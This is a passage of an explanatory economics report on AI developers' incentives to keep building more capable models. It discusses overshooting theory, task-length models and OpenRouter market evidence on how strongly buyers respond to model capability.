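# Does an AI capability race slow when better models stop paying, and what keeps firms racing?

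## What a firm gains from a better model

Companies that develop artificial intelligence spend heavily to build models more capable than their rivals'. An AI model is a program that a developer trains on large amounts of text and other data and then runs to answer questions, write software or do longer pieces of work. Its capability is the difficulty and length of the tasks it can reliably complete. A frontier model is one of the most capable available at a given date, and a capability race is a competition in which firms invest to have the most capable model.

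At the end of 2026, three American companies sell the most capable publicly available models: Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and Google (Gemini). Behind them is a larger group that includes Meta and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. Many of the Chinese models are open-weight, meaning the developer publishes the trained parameters and anyone with enough computers can run them. Several companies can then sell access to the same model at a price close to what it costs to run.

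Developers earn money from models in a few ways. People and companies pay monthly subscriptions for a chatbot or a coding assistant. Firms that build their own software on top of a model usually pay per token, the unit in which a language model reads and writes, often a short word or a piece of a longer one. Developers charge one price for the tokens a model reads and another for the tokens it writes. Some developers also add models to their existing products, as Google does with its search engine and office software, and may earn money from them through advertising or software sales.

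AI use and revenue have grown very fast. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, studied OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to models from nearly every major developer. Its traffic rose from 12 billion tokens a week in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*. In October, Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, put OpenAI's revenue at an annual rate of $50 billion. That rate isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's six-month total. Both figures are much smaller than the roughly $800 billion that Anthropic has committed to spend on computing power, according to the commentator Mowshowitz's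 (2026) reading of the company's share-sale filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

In many mature markets, firms compete on performance until buyers stop rewarding further improvements, then turn to competing on something else. *The Power Game* (2026), a theoretical paper on the AI race, argues that AI may depart from this pattern, with the leading developers still racing after ordinary consumers are satisfied. Separating the different things a firm gains from a better model helps explain how this could happen.

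### The five parts of the incentive

Economists measure a firm's incentive to innovate as a difference between two futures. Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, defines it as the profit the firm can earn if it invests in research and development, less the profit it would earn if it did not. For an AI developer deciding whether to build its next model, that difference has five parts:

1. extra revenue because buyers value the improvement itself;
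2. revenue the firm takes from rivals;
3. revenue the firm keeps that rivals would otherwise have taken;
4. gains outside the product market;
5. minus the cost of building the model.

Revenue here means revenue after the cost of serving customers. A subscriber who moves from the firm's old model to its new one at the same monthly fee adds no revenue, even if they are happier with the new model.

A better model lets a firm keep revenue it would otherwise lose to rivals, a gain that is easy to overlook because it never appears as growth. Suppose a firm earns $10 billion a year. If it builds nothing, rivals' new models will take $4 billion of its business and leave it with $6 billion. If it builds a new model, it will keep that business, charge its present customers $0.5 billion more, and bring in $1 billion from other firms' customers, for a total of $11.5 billion. The model costs $3 billion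 a year, which leaves $8.5 billion. Either way the firm ends up with less than the $10 billion it has today, but it has $2.5 billion more if it builds the model than if it doesn't. Building would still be worthwhile if its present customers paid no more than they do now.

The same fear can affect when a firm releases a model as well as whether it builds one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a developer that risks losing market share to less cautious competitors by holding a model back for extra testing.

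Gains outside the product market are harder to quantify. They include any large prize a firm expects for being first to reach some future level of capability; Mowshowitz thinks the core of Anthropic's business plan is AI that speeds up its own development. They can also include progress toward aims other than money. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic tells investors that it must weigh their financial interests against a stated public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI.

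The rest of the analysis distinguishes two kinds of return within the first three items. The absolute return to capability is the profit that comes from buyers valuing an improvement, whatever rivals do. The relative return is the profit from taking customers from rivals or not losing customers to them. In the example above, the absolute return is $0.5 billion and the relative return is $5 billion. Economists call taking customers from rivals business stealing, a term that Mankiw and Whinston (1986) used in *Free entry and social inefficiency* for new firms reducing the sales of existing ones. Beath, Katsoulacos and Ulph (1989) made a related distinction in *Strategic R&D Policy*, their study of patent races, between the "profit incentive" and the "competitive threat". The two pairs do not match exactly, because customers won from a rival can also add to the profit incentive.

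Relative returns largely cancel across the industry, because one firm's gain is usually a rival's loss. Every firm can therefore have a strong reason to spend, even though the firms together gain little beyond what buyers pay for the improvement. The exception is customers who would otherwise have used a free model or no AI at all.

Zhang and colleagues put the split into a formula. In their model, buyers choose among competing versions on capability and price. If one version's capability rises by 1 percent and all prices stay where they are, its profit rises by about

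1 + θ(1 − s) percent,

where s is the version's market share and θ (theta) is the capability-sensitivity of demand, meaning how strongly a model's share responds to its capability. The 1 is the absolute return: each customer gets more out of a better model and buys more tokens. The term θ(1 − s) is the relative return from winning customers, and it shrinks as the firm grows, because fewer customers are left to win. When a rival improves by 1 percent, the firm loses θ times that rival's share. On one of their two capability scales the authors estimate θ at about 3. A version with a fifth of the market would then gain 3.4 percent in profit from a 1 percent improvement, 2.4 points of it from winning customers. It would lose 0.9 percent each time a rival with 30 percent of the market improved by the same amount.

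The 1 is Zhang and colleagues' assumption that use rises in step with capability, not an estimate. The estimate of θ comes from OpenRouter, where a buyer can change supplier by editing one string of code. Customers with long contracts or deep integrations presumably respond less. θ could also change. If buyers could no longer tell a better model from a worse one, θ would fall towards zero, and so would the relative return. The most important case for whether the race continues lies in between, where a buyer will not pay extra for the better model but still picks it when the prices are equal.

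Shapiro (2012), in *Competition and Innovation*, says the relative return depends on two conditions. First, firms must be able to win sales from rivals, since a better product attracts few customers when they stay with their current supplier out of habit or because switching is expensive. Second, the innovator must be able to keep its advantage for a time, because rapid imitation leaves even a successful innovator with thin margins.

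### Three ways for returns to flatten

When people say that returns to better models are flattening, they may mean that spending more on compute (the computing work that goes into training) now adds less capability, that more capability adds less usefulness to buyers, or that more usefulness adds less profit for the developer.

Suppose a firm builds a model with ten times the compute of its last one, and this doubles the length of the tasks the model can complete. Each doubling saves a typical customer $40 a month, and the firm raises its price by a quarter of that saving, so its profit per customer goes up by $10 a month. The table shows how this result changes when each link in the chain is halved in turn.

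| | Doublings of task length from ten times the compute | Customer's monthly saving per doubling | Part of the saving the firm keeps | Added monthly profit per customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | $40 | 25% | $10 |
| Compute buys less capability | 0.5 | $40 | 25% | $5 |
| Capability buys less usefulness | 1 | $20 | 25% | $5 |
| Usefulness earns less profit | 1 | $40 | 12.5% | $5 |

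An outsider who sees only the profits cannot tell these cases apart.

The best documented of the three is the shrinking gain in capability from more compute. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (Hao and Merrill, 2026) combines the measured relation between model size, data and quality with a simple theory of the firm. With the values it uses, ten times the training compute multiplies a model's quality by only about 1.4. Quality there means how closely the model predicts text, which is related to capability as defined here but not identical to it. In an early estimate from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, raising a computing budget from $10 million to $100 million lifted the share of AI-written programs that passed their tests from about 65 to about 75 percent, and a billion dollars would have raised it to only about 80. Record scores at the time were already higher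 than that, because people had found cleverer ways to use existing models. The estimate covers only the effect of more compute with unchanged methods, and in practice methods usually change.

Whether further gains in capability become less useful to a buyer depends on whether the buyer can choose longer tasks. *The Power Game* treats a task as a chain of steps in which one failure ruins the whole task. If a household's tasks have ten steps, a model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time completes about 90 percent of them. At 99.9 percent per step it completes 99 percent, and at 99.99 percent it completes 99.9 percent, so the household notices the first improvement but hardly notices the second. A business that can choose longer tasks keeps benefiting, because the longest task the model completes at least half the time grows from about 69 steps to 690 and then to 6,900. Each improvement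 lets the business use the model for work it couldn't do before. This argument is theoretical, and *The Power Game* doesn't measure how much of the market resembles the household and how much resembles the business.

Hao and Merrill treat this link separately from the first, using one number for how fast an AI model's quality rises with its size and another for how fast the price buyers will pay rises with quality. In their default case, each doubling of quality adds the same amount to the highest price the firm could charge. Under other settings, that price levels off at a ceiling or rises in a straight line. They assume a single seller, so their model covers the absolute return and the cost but not the relative return.

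Competition mainly affects how much a firm earns from a model's usefulness. An extremely useful model can earn its maker nothing. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) notes that if customers could switch providers without difficulty, the providers would cut prices until none of them gained anything from serving clients. In *Power Couple?* (2026), a study of AI growth and energy investment, two developers first choose how capable to make their models and then what to charge. Competition between them can make revenue rise more slowly as capability increases. In both cases, customers get most of the benefit of the better model.

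If extra compute adds little capability, a better training method can restore the gains, but it won't help if customers have no use for a more capable model. Margins can also be thin while customers still want the better model. A firm that stops improving may then lose those customers, so its return from improving, compared with stopping, can stay high even while the industry as a whole earns little.

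### What "slower" would mean

"The race slows" is just as ambiguous. It can mean that total spending falls, that capability advances more slowly, or that firms put their effort into something other than capability, such as price.

Capability can keep rising when spending doesn't, because each dollar buys more every year. Using trend estimates from the research group Epoch AI, Hao and Merrill assume that the compute in large training runs grows about fivefold a year, that hardware delivers 1.37 times as much computation per dollar each year, and that better methods triple what a given amount of compute achieves. On those figures, a developer that froze its training budget would still increase its effective compute about fourfold each year (1.37 × 3), compared with about fifteenfold at the recent pace (5 × 3). Progress would slow but still be far from over. This calculation somewhat overstates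 growth under a frozen budget, since the research that produces better methods also takes money and compute. Conversely, if added compute improves capability less than it used to, progress can slow even while spending rises.

A firm can also shift effort away from the frontier without spending less. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, point out that not all users choose the smartest system, because they also care about cost, speed, style and reliability. A developer could keep its whole research staff and budget but use them to make last year's capability cheaper, and the frontier would then advance less.

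A shift towards competing on price is hard to observe, because firms use new models to compete on price and capability together. Zhang and colleagues find that the price of a given level of capability fell by about 71 percent a year between early 2024 and October 2026. Almost all of that fall came from new models that offered more for the money, rather than from developers cutting the prices of models already on sale. A falling price of capability is therefore weak evidence that firms have stopped racing on performance. Testing whether they have would require measuring how fast the best models are improving.

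## How buyers come to stop paying for performance

The best-known account of how buyers lose interest in better products comes from Clayton Christensen, a Harvard Business School professor who studied computer disk drive makers. *Disruptive Innovation* (Christensen, McDonald and colleagues, 2018) restates his argument that in many industries, technology improves faster than customers' demand for performance grows. Established firms then sell products that are more advanced than most of their customers need, which is called overshooting.

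A small difference in growth rates is enough for a product to outgrow its customers' needs. Suppose a product meets half of a typical customer's needs and improves by 30 percent a year, while those needs grow by 10 percent a year. The product catches up in a little over four years, and after eight it offers nearly twice what the customer needs.

Christensen argued that once a product performs well enough, buyers start to choose on reliability, then convenience, then price. The leading firms often keep improving performance anyway, because their most demanding customers still pay well for it. That leaves room at the bottom of the market for a product that is worse on the usual measure but smaller, cheaper or easier to use. Christensen called such products disruptive, and most of the debate since has been about whether they bring down established firms. For a capability race, the earlier shift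 in buyers' priorities matters more, because buyers can stop paying for better performance without any leading firm failing.

### Why overshooting is hard to predict

King and Baatartogtokh (2015), in *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?*, checked the theory against 77 cases that Christensen and Michael Raynor had used as examples. They asked at least one expert on each case whether it showed four elements of the theory, including overshooting. In 60 of the 77 cases, the experts thought the established firms were not exceeding their customers' needs and were not likely to. Only seven cases had all four elements.

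The experts said hand-drawn animation gave way to computer animation because it cost too much, not because it was better than audiences wanted. Local computer networks became much faster, they said, but customers kept finding uses for the extra speed. An expert on surgery questioned whether overshooting was possible there, since it would seem to mean "too little risk of death."

Two of the replies in *Debating Disruptive Innovation*, by Vázquez Sampere, Bienenstock and Zuckerman, criticise the method. Vázquez Sampere objects that the theory has more than four elements and that 79 experts are too few to judge 77 industries. Bienenstock argues that the percentage of matching cases is meaningless because Christensen never set out to explain every reason a successful business declines. These objections defend the theory as a whole better than they defend overshooting. At least 22 of the 60 negative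 verdicts would have to be wrong for overshooting to appear in most of the cases.

A better defence is that some disruptions don't need overshooting. Christensen and colleagues distinguish products that enter at the bottom of an existing market from products that create a new one by serving people who previously went without. Early mobile phones cost more than landlines, as Raynor points out in Deloitte's *Of waves and ripples*, but they worked where landlines didn't. Some of the 60 cases may be of the second kind. If so, the theory survives, but overshooting is less common than the popular version of the theory suggests.

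Critics also say the theory explains the past better than it predicts the future. Digitopoly's *The easy target that is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation* (2014) argues that the theory's own logic rules out prediction, and that Christensen was wrong about the iPhone because he ignored this. King and Baatartogtokh cite other failed forecasts, including one that ultrasound would displace X-ray imaging. Raynor replies that the theory supports "informed probabilistic predictions", and Christensen's *What is disruptive innovation* (2015) says that later refinements allow more accurate predictions of which businesses will grow.

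Those replies concern which firms will succeed. Predicting overshooting is harder because it requires forecasting what customers will find to do with performance they can't yet use. In 2003 Christensen and Raynor wrote that processors had become much faster than mainstream customers could use. Twelve years later, King and Baatartogtokh observed that many people felt they needed to carry what was in effect a supercomputer for taking pictures and chatting with friends. The same difficulty applies to the claim that AI has already overshot, which the Christensen Institute's *Are frontier AI models overshooting the Job to Be Done?* (2026) tests against usage data.

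### Buyers with a minimum requirement

Adner and Levinthal (2001), in *Demand Heterogeneity and Technology Evolution*, built a model in which willingness to pay for improvements falls because of how buyers value performance. Each buyer has a minimum requirement and won't take a product below it at any price. Above the minimum, extra performance is always welcome, but each addition is worth less than the one before. The highest price a buyer will pay is

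P = P₀ × B^(α/(1 − α)),

where P₀ is what the buyer would pay for a product that just meets the requirement, and B is 1 plus the units of performance above it. The number α, which lies between 0 and 0.5, is the weight the buyer gives to performance relative to price.

Adner and Levinthal mostly use α = 0.2, which makes the exponent one quarter. A buyer who would pay $20 for a product that just meets the requirement would pay $3.78 more for the first extra unit of performance, but only $0.61 more for the sixteenth. The price a buyer will pay keeps rising with performance, but the increases become too small to cover the cost of supplying the extra units.

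They then simulated a market of 100 buyers with different requirements and budgets. In each of 100 periods, two competing firms could improve the product (which raised its production cost), make it cheaper to produce, or do some of each. When the product started out crude, the firms first improved it until it met the requirements of enough buyers, then cut costs to reach buyers who found it good enough but too expensive. When the product started out advanced and expensive, the firms cut costs from the start, as happened with satellite navigation when it moved from government agencies to ordinary buyers.

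In the last phase, nearly everyone had a product that was good enough, and whether firms kept innovating depended on competition. A monopolist stopped innovating altogether in period 50 of the run that Adner and Levinthal show. The two competing firms kept improving the product while its price stayed roughly level, because buyers who would pay almost nothing extra for a better product still chose it when the alternative cost the same. Improvement therefore still had a relative return, even though its absolute return had almost disappeared. Adner and Levinthal see the same pattern in personal computers, whose average price stayed near $2,000 between 1992 and 1996 while their computing power more than quadrupled.

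So overshooting doesn't by itself end competition on performance. But three features of the simulation make continued improvement easier than it would be in practice. Development costs the firms nothing, and an improvement only changes the cost of making each unit. Each firm compares its next product with the one its rival sells today, so it never anticipates that the rival will match the improvement and cancel the gain. Buyers also always know which product is better. A firm that had to spend billions on the next model, and expected rivals to match it within months, would have a weaker reason to keep improving its product.

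Adner's follow-up, *When Are Technologies Disruptive?* (2002), adds a competing technology. Once two products both satisfy a buyer, price differences matter more than performance differences, so a cheaper, weaker product can win. This account is closer to Christensen's, and it requires a rival willing to sell at a noticeably lower price.

Both Christensen's account and the simulation depend on what buyers require. Adner and Levinthal hold each buyer's requirement fixed, but they point out that new software such as Windows 95 kept raising the performance that computer buyers needed. Requirements can also fall, as in 1997, when the internet gave people a use for computers less powerful than the standard ones, and machines under $1,000 began to sell. Buyers' requirements come from the tasks they want to do, which a more capable AI model may change.

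### Fixed tasks and longer tasks

*The Power Game* is an unsigned draft, so readers have only its mathematics to rely on, which anyone can check. A short derivation supports the contrast described earlier between households with fixed tasks and businesses that can choose longer ones. The draft measures capability by a number q. Each step of a task fails at a rate λ = e^(−q), and a task of n steps succeeds with probability e^(−λn). Raising q by 1 cuts the failure rate by about 63 percent.

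Take a household with three tasks, of 5, 20 and 50 steps, each worth $10 if the model completes it. The expected value of the list is

10 × (e^(−5λ) + e^(−20λ) + e^(−50λ)) dollars.

As capability rises, λ approaches zero and each term in the brackets approaches 1, so the total approaches $30 and can't exceed it. The rate of gain from further capability also approaches zero, because it is never more than N × e^(−q), where N is the sum of each task's length times its value ($750 here).

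A producer who can choose the length of the task faces a different problem. Suppose a completed task of n steps is worth b × n^a, where b sets the scale and a says how fast value grows with length. The expected value is b × n^a × e^(−λn). Longer tasks are worth more but fail more often. Taking the logarithm and setting its derivative with respect to n to zero gives a/n = λ, so the best length is

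n* = a/λ = a × e^q.

Substituting that length into the expected value gives b × (a/e)^a × e^(aq), which grows without limit as q rises. The table shows both cases at three levels of capability, with a = 1 and b = $1.

| Capability q | Success per step | Household's list (at most $30) | Producer's best task length | Expected value of that task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95.1% | $12.32 | 20 steps | $7.39 |
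| 5 | 99.3% | $25.55 | 148 steps | $54.60 |
| 7 | 99.9% | $29.33 | 1,097 steps | $403.43 |

The household gains $13.23 from the first improvement and $3.78 from the second. The producer's expected value rises more than sevenfold each time. Different example numbers would change the dollar amounts but not the pattern. In this model, returns flatten only where the set of tasks is fixed. One company can have both kinds of work, such as a fixed list of routine correspondence and a software project that it could make as ambitious as the AI allows.

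The exponential growth is less dramatic than it looks because q is a logarithmic scale. Halving the failure rate multiplies the producer's value by 2^a, which is a doubling when a = 1. The formula does not include the cost of halving the failure rate.

### Where the argument can fail

At the best length, the producer's task succeeds with probability e^(−a). With a = 1, it fails 63 percent of the time, however capable the AI model is. The producer accepts this because a failure is assumed to cost nothing. If each failure instead cost as much as a success earned, the producer would choose tasks about a third as long and succeed 73 percent of the time. Expected value would be about 61 percent lower at every level of capability, but it would grow just as fast.

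Another assumption is that every step has the same independent chance of failing. Real tasks differ in difficulty, which matters a lot for long ones. If all tasks are equally hard, a model that gets 99 percent of steps right completes less than 1 percent of 500-step tasks. If it gets 99.9 percent of steps right on half the tasks and 98.1 percent on the other half, its average is still 99 percent, but it completes about 30 percent of 500-step tasks. An average error rate can therefore make long tasks look less feasible than they are.

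Errors that a better model can't prevent weaken the argument more. A customer may supply a wrong figure, an outside system may break, or someone may change the instructions halfway through. Suppose such problems ruin one step in a thousand, however capable the model is. The producer's three values in the table become about $7, $48 and $192, and no improvement in the model can raise the value above $368. Returns then flatten for the producer too, although the producer can still choose which tasks to take on.

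Models can also correct some of their own mistakes, a possibility that *The Power Game* leaves out. *The Task Frontier Race* (2026), another unsigned draft, adds it. If each attempt at a stage of a task succeeds with probability p, and the system can retry ℓ times, the stage succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^(1 + ℓ).

If each attempt at a stage has a 90 percent chance of success, allowing one retry raises the stage's chance to 99 percent and allowing two raises it to 99.9 percent. A task with 100 such stages almost never succeeds without retries, but it succeeds about 37 percent of the time with one retry per stage and 90 percent with two.

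Retries help only if the system can detect a mistake and undo it. The draft calls tasks that allow this forgiving, and other tasks fragile. Programming can be forgiving even when the task is long, because the system can test a program and reverse a bad change, while a driving manoeuvre is fragile despite being short. The formula is also optimistic in treating each attempt as independent, because a model that has misread a request may well misread it again. The draft sets a separate limit on how long a chain of dependent steps a system can coordinate, and retries don't raise it.

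For a buyer with a fixed list of tasks, retries lower the level of performance beyond which a better model adds little. A model that succeeds on 90 percent of attempts at each step completes a ten-step task 35 percent of the time without retries and 99 percent of the time with up to two retries per step. If retries are cheap, this buyer has little reason to pay for a better model. Among buyers with longer tasks, the draft predicts that cheap models will catch up fastest where the work is forgiving, while the most capable models will keep a price premium where mistakes are costly or hard to see. If that is right, programmers could keep gaining from longer tasks while the leading developer earns a shrinking premium for making them possible.

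The argument depends most on the assumption that a task's value keeps growing with its length. Length isn't valuable in itself, and many long jobs can already be done in pieces, with a person checking each result before the next piece begins. Suppose each check costs $5. For a 1,000-step project, a model that can manage 20 steps at a time needs 50 checks, costing $250. At 148 steps it needs seven, costing $35, and at 1,097 steps it needs one, costing $5. The first improvement saves $215 and the second only $30. For this buyer, returns flatten much as they do for the household, unless longer runs make possible projects that weren't worth attempting in pieces.

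Running costs can also impose a limit. If value grows more slowly than task length (a below 1) and each step costs the same to run, additional steps eventually cost more than they add. With a = 0.5, b = $1 and a cost of one cent per step, even a model that never failed would do best with tasks of 2,500 steps, for a net value of $25. Halving the cost per step would quadruple the best length and double the net value, so cheaper computing can revive demand for capability.

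So whether producers' demand keeps growing depends heavily on *a*, which *The Power Game* suggests estimating from prices. In its model, a leading seller can charge more than a weaker one in proportion to the extra value its model creates. If a model that completes tasks four times as long sells for twice the price, *a* is 0.5. If it sells for the same price, *a* is zero, and buyers are paying nothing for the extra length. The estimate holds only if customers don't also use their access to improve their own models, and it fails where the leader refuses to sell its best model, because there is no price to observe.

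## Whether AI buyers still pay for more capability

The most detailed evidence on how buyers respond to capability comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt its history from 437 archived copies of its web pages and, for the latest months, from OpenRouter's own data feed. The data cover 358 model versions from 41 developers and nearly every week from February 2024 to October 2026. For each version, they include the number of tokens customers bought each week and the price. A version is one fixed set of trained parameters, such as the Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic released in June 2024.

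The capability measure uses results from Artificial Analysis, an organisation that runs every widely available model through the same tests. Tests go out of date as models master them, so a statistical model puts old and new tests on one scale. On that scale, OpenAI's GPT-4o of May 2024 is zero, and one unit is one standard deviation, a measure of how widely capability varies among the models on sale. The capability of the best model on the market rose by 1.03 units a year.

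### How fast a model loses its customers

Zhang and colleagues count a version as frontier if its capability at launch is in the top tenth of all versions available that week. They measure its decline from the fourth week, because customers take a little time to adopt a new model. From that point, the median frontier version loses half of its share of OpenRouter's revenue within 12 weeks, three quarters within 20, and about 96 percent within a year. GPT-4o's share rose to 18 percent and was below 1 percent a year after its launch.

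A version's income can hold up as its share falls if the market grows fast enough. OpenRouter's revenue grew about twelvefold over a typical frontier version's first year, so the median version still on sale at the end of that year earned only 8 percent less than at the start. But OpenRouter grew faster than its suppliers. If the market had grown only as fast as the largest developers' total revenue, the version's income would have fallen by 67 to 78 percent.

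On average, newer versions from rival developers took 84 percent of the share that an old version lost, and newer versions from its own developer took 14 percent. If customers who leave an old version tend to stay with the same developer, that developer's share of the loss rises to about a third, while the rivals' share stays close to four fifths.

The study estimated these figures using a reference group: versions at least 26 weeks old whose price had not changed, and whose appeal it assumed was constant. When the reference group loses share, something else must have become more attractive. Comparing months with and without a rival release wouldn't have worked, because there are hardly any months without one. With any minimum age from 12 to 45 weeks, the rivals' part stays between 76 and 90 percent. At 52 weeks it drops to 53 percent, but then no version is old enough to serve as a reference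 in the first year of data. The result also rests on only 28 versions, so it is safer to describe the rivals' part as "most" than as "84 percent".

Existing customers were clearly replacing their models, so the decline did not come only from new customers choosing new ones. Within 277 applications that buy through OpenRouter, frontier versions lost share about three quarters as fast as they did on the whole marketplace. The true speed within applications is probably higher, because a version disappears from the data once it leaves an application's top ten.

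Those customers may have switched quickly to save money rather than to get more capability. New versions also offer the same capability for less, so a buyer who already had all the performance they needed would still switch. Separating the two motives requires comparing models that differ in capability but cost the same.

### How much capability affects the choice

That comparison gives θ, which measures how strongly demand responds to capability. Zhang and colleagues estimate it at 2.74 per unit of capability by comparing versions from the same developer, adjusting for the week, price, speed and the amount of text a model can take in at once. In their model, a version's share is proportional to e^(θk), where k is its capability, so a version one unit more capable than another at the same price gets about 15 times the share (e^2.74). The θ of about 3 in the earlier profit formula comes from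 their other scale, which measures capability in proportional terms.

The same model predicts how fast a version fades. Suppose all its rivals improve by g units a year while the version stays as it is. Its own e^(θk) is fixed, and everyone else's grows at a rate of θg. The others make up 1 − s of the market, where s is the version's share, so its share shrinks at a yearly rate of

θ(1 − s)g log points.

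A fall of one log point leaves about 37 percent of the starting value. The average frontier version has a share of about 1.6 percent in its first year, so the formula gives a yearly loss of 2.74 × 0.984 × 1.03, or 2.78 log points. At that rate, a version loses half its share in 13 weeks and 94 percent in a year. Measured directly, without θ or g, the loss to other products was 2.56 log points, so the formula's estimate is only slightly too high. The formula also applies to a whole developer. If a developer with 27 percent of the market stopped releasing models, it would lose share at 2.07 log points a year and have about an eighth of its original share left after one year.

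The estimates also imply how much extra buyers will pay for a better model. Zhang and colleagues use λ (lambda) for the sensitivity of a version's share to its price. A version that is one unit better can cost e^(θ/λ) times as much per token without losing share. Their methods give values of λ from 0.69 to about 2, so the multiple could be anywhere from about 4 to 50. They think the lowest λ is probably an underestimate, because expensive models may have advantages that the tests miss, so 4 is the safer figure. One unit is roughly a year of progress at the frontier, so even on this cautious figure, this year's best model could cost about four times as much per token as last year's best and attract just as much business.

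Advantages that the tests miss could also inflate θ. For example, a developer's more capable models may be more reliable too, and customers may be paying for the reliability. Of the several alternative measures of capability tried, one using only tests of knowledge gave a θ of 2.48, and one using only tests of agentic work, in which a model carries out a task over many steps, gave 2.00. Some of the drop is expected from using fewer tests, and neither measure brings θ near zero.

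A high θ is evidence of a large relative return, meaning that the better model wins the customer. It is weak evidence about the absolute return, because it compares models that are on sale at the same time. If every developer's model improved by one unit overnight, no version's share would change, and θ would not show whether customers would spend more in total.

### Which uses reward a better model

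OpenRouter sorts its traffic into twelve uses, and sensitivity varies widely among them. The table covers nine of them and gives two estimates of θ because the data changed in 2025.

| Use | Share of tokens | θ, April 2024 to May 2025 | θ, all weeks to October 2026 | Weeks for a frontier version to lose half its share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 50.7% | 3.0 | 1.9 | 9 |
| Technology | 21.7% | 2.1 | 1.0 | 14 |
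| Science | 10.3% | 1.7 | 0.7 | 15 |
| Role-play | 9.7% | 2.2 | 0.6 | 29 |
| Finance | 2.5% | 2.2 | 0.7 | 19 |
| Legal | 0.9% | 1.5 | 0.4 | 22 |
| Translation | 0.9% | 1.8 | 0.2 | no decline |
| Health | 0.8% | 1.6 | 0.3 | 38 |
| Trivia | 0.1% | 0.5 | 0.0 | 37 |

Programming buyers are the most sensitive on both estimates, and programming models fall out of use fastest. Trivia buyers are the least sensitive, and their θ could easily be zero. The estimates for the other uses are too close, given their margins of error, to rank with any confidence.

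With the earlier values of θ, the formula predicts the speed of decline well for the typical use, with a median ratio of actual to predicted decline of 1.02. It is less accurate for individual uses. Programming models lost share 38 percent faster than predicted, and role-play models lost it 38 percent more slowly.

Translation is the clear exception, since the formula predicts a steady decline and there was none. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to slow adoption. Translation customers keep adopting a version for most of its first year, which offsets the loss of those who leave. Versions more than a year old handle 12 percent of translation tokens, compared with 0.2 percent in programming. The lack of a decline could mean that translation customers are satisfied with old models or just slow to change them.

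The later column of θ matters more for overshooting. Taken literally, it would mean that buyers outside programming and technology now care little which model is better. Zhang and colleagues distrust it with good reason, because the newest data list only the 50 largest models in each use. Weak models that attracted few customers are missing, which hides much of the penalty for being worse. The researchers therefore rely on the earlier column, so their best estimates by use are a year and a half old.

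### Whether sensitivity is falling

The missing models don't explain all of the drop. Across the whole marketplace, where the data are better, θ also fell, from 3.19 before May 2025 to 2.56 in the year after, while sensitivity to price barely changed.

Zhang and colleagues call the decline genuine. They consider the growth of programming agents a likely but unproven cause, because buyers of these agents concentrate on a few nearly equal frontier versions. The spread in capability among the five largest paid versions fell from 0.40 units to 0.28, even though the spread among all versions on sale grew. When the leading models are hard to tell apart, capability has less effect on which one a customer picks.

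This differs from overshooting, because these buyers were concentrating on the most capable models rather than moving to weaker, cheaper ones, as buyers with more performance than they need would. The drop in θ from 3.19 to 2.56 may also be partly chance. The earlier estimate is imprecise, and the difference of 0.63 is smaller than its standard error, which is about 0.74 if the two estimates are independent. In any case, the drop has had little effect on the race so far. Under the formula, a frontier version loses 96 percent of its share in a year when θ is 3.19 and about 93 percent when θ is 2.56.

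These two estimates stop in May 2026, and most of the evidence for overshooting comes from the months after that. Including the weeks up to October lowers the figure for the whole period only from 2.74 to 2.54, but a few months can't change an average over more than two years by much.

### The case that AI has overshot

Chris Selland, an analyst, began collecting OpenRouter's daily figures in August 2026 to test Christensen's idea on AI. Selland's *Are Frontier Models Overshooting?* (2026) reports that about 80 percent of tokens went to models priced below $1 per million tokens read, and only 3.3 percent went to models priced at $5 or more. In November, when the measure covered more than 190 trillion tokens a week, he presented it as an "overshoot index" in the Christensen Institute article.

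Other token counts show a similar trend. The investor Tunguz (2026) found that, among OpenRouter's most popular models, those scoring within 10 percent of the best one handled about 17.5 percent of tokens between November and January, and 14.6 percent between March and May. At Vercel, which runs a similar gateway for software developers, open-weight models' share of tokens rose from 11 percent in April 2026 to a record 62 percent on 22 August, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026). By October, The Information had published *Leading-Edge AI Models Are Losing Their Allure With Developers*.

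Businesses that buy directly from developers also economised. Ramp, a corporate spending platform, can see what its American customers pay AI companies. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) reported that the average price they paid fell from $1.15 per million tokens in March to $0.68 in early September. Frontier models' share of tokens fell from a peak of 53 percent in August to 45 percent, still above its level at the start of July. Some firms had made a cheaper model the default for all staff. A month earlier, Ramp Economics Lab's *Cracks in the AI thesis* had reported that business uptake of Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic frontier model, was below expectations.

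Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, told Fortune that businesses were still willing to pay high prices, but that the mid-tier models "are also really good" (Roytburg, 2026, *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*). This is close to what Christensen described, but it doesn't fully explain the lower prices, since OpenAI and Anthropic were cutting their own at the same time.

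Selland doesn't think the data settle the matter, and his reasons apply to most charts of this kind. Price cuts can make the expensive end of the market seem to collapse. For a while, his figures showed models at $5 and above losing 34 percent of their volume while the whole market grew by 68 percent. He then found that one developer had cut one model's price from $5 to $2.50, and a few days later to $2. This moved the model's 1.64 trillion weekly tokens out of the expensive group without any customer changing their behaviour. With that model kept at its old price, the group's volume rose by 2 percent.

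The expensive group still had a smaller share of a larger market. But the cheap models were taking share mostly from mid-priced models, which to Selland looks more like ordinary price competition than weakening demand.

He also points out that overshooting means customers get more performance than they need, while usage data show only what they choose. Companies may buy a more capable model than they need because the expensive option is safer for the employee choosing it, or they may pick a cheap model that does the job badly. He proposes taking real business tasks, deciding in advance what counts as a good enough result, and finding the cheapest model that achieves it. Repeating this every few months would show whether the cheapest adequate model was falling further behind the frontier.

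### Tokens and dollars

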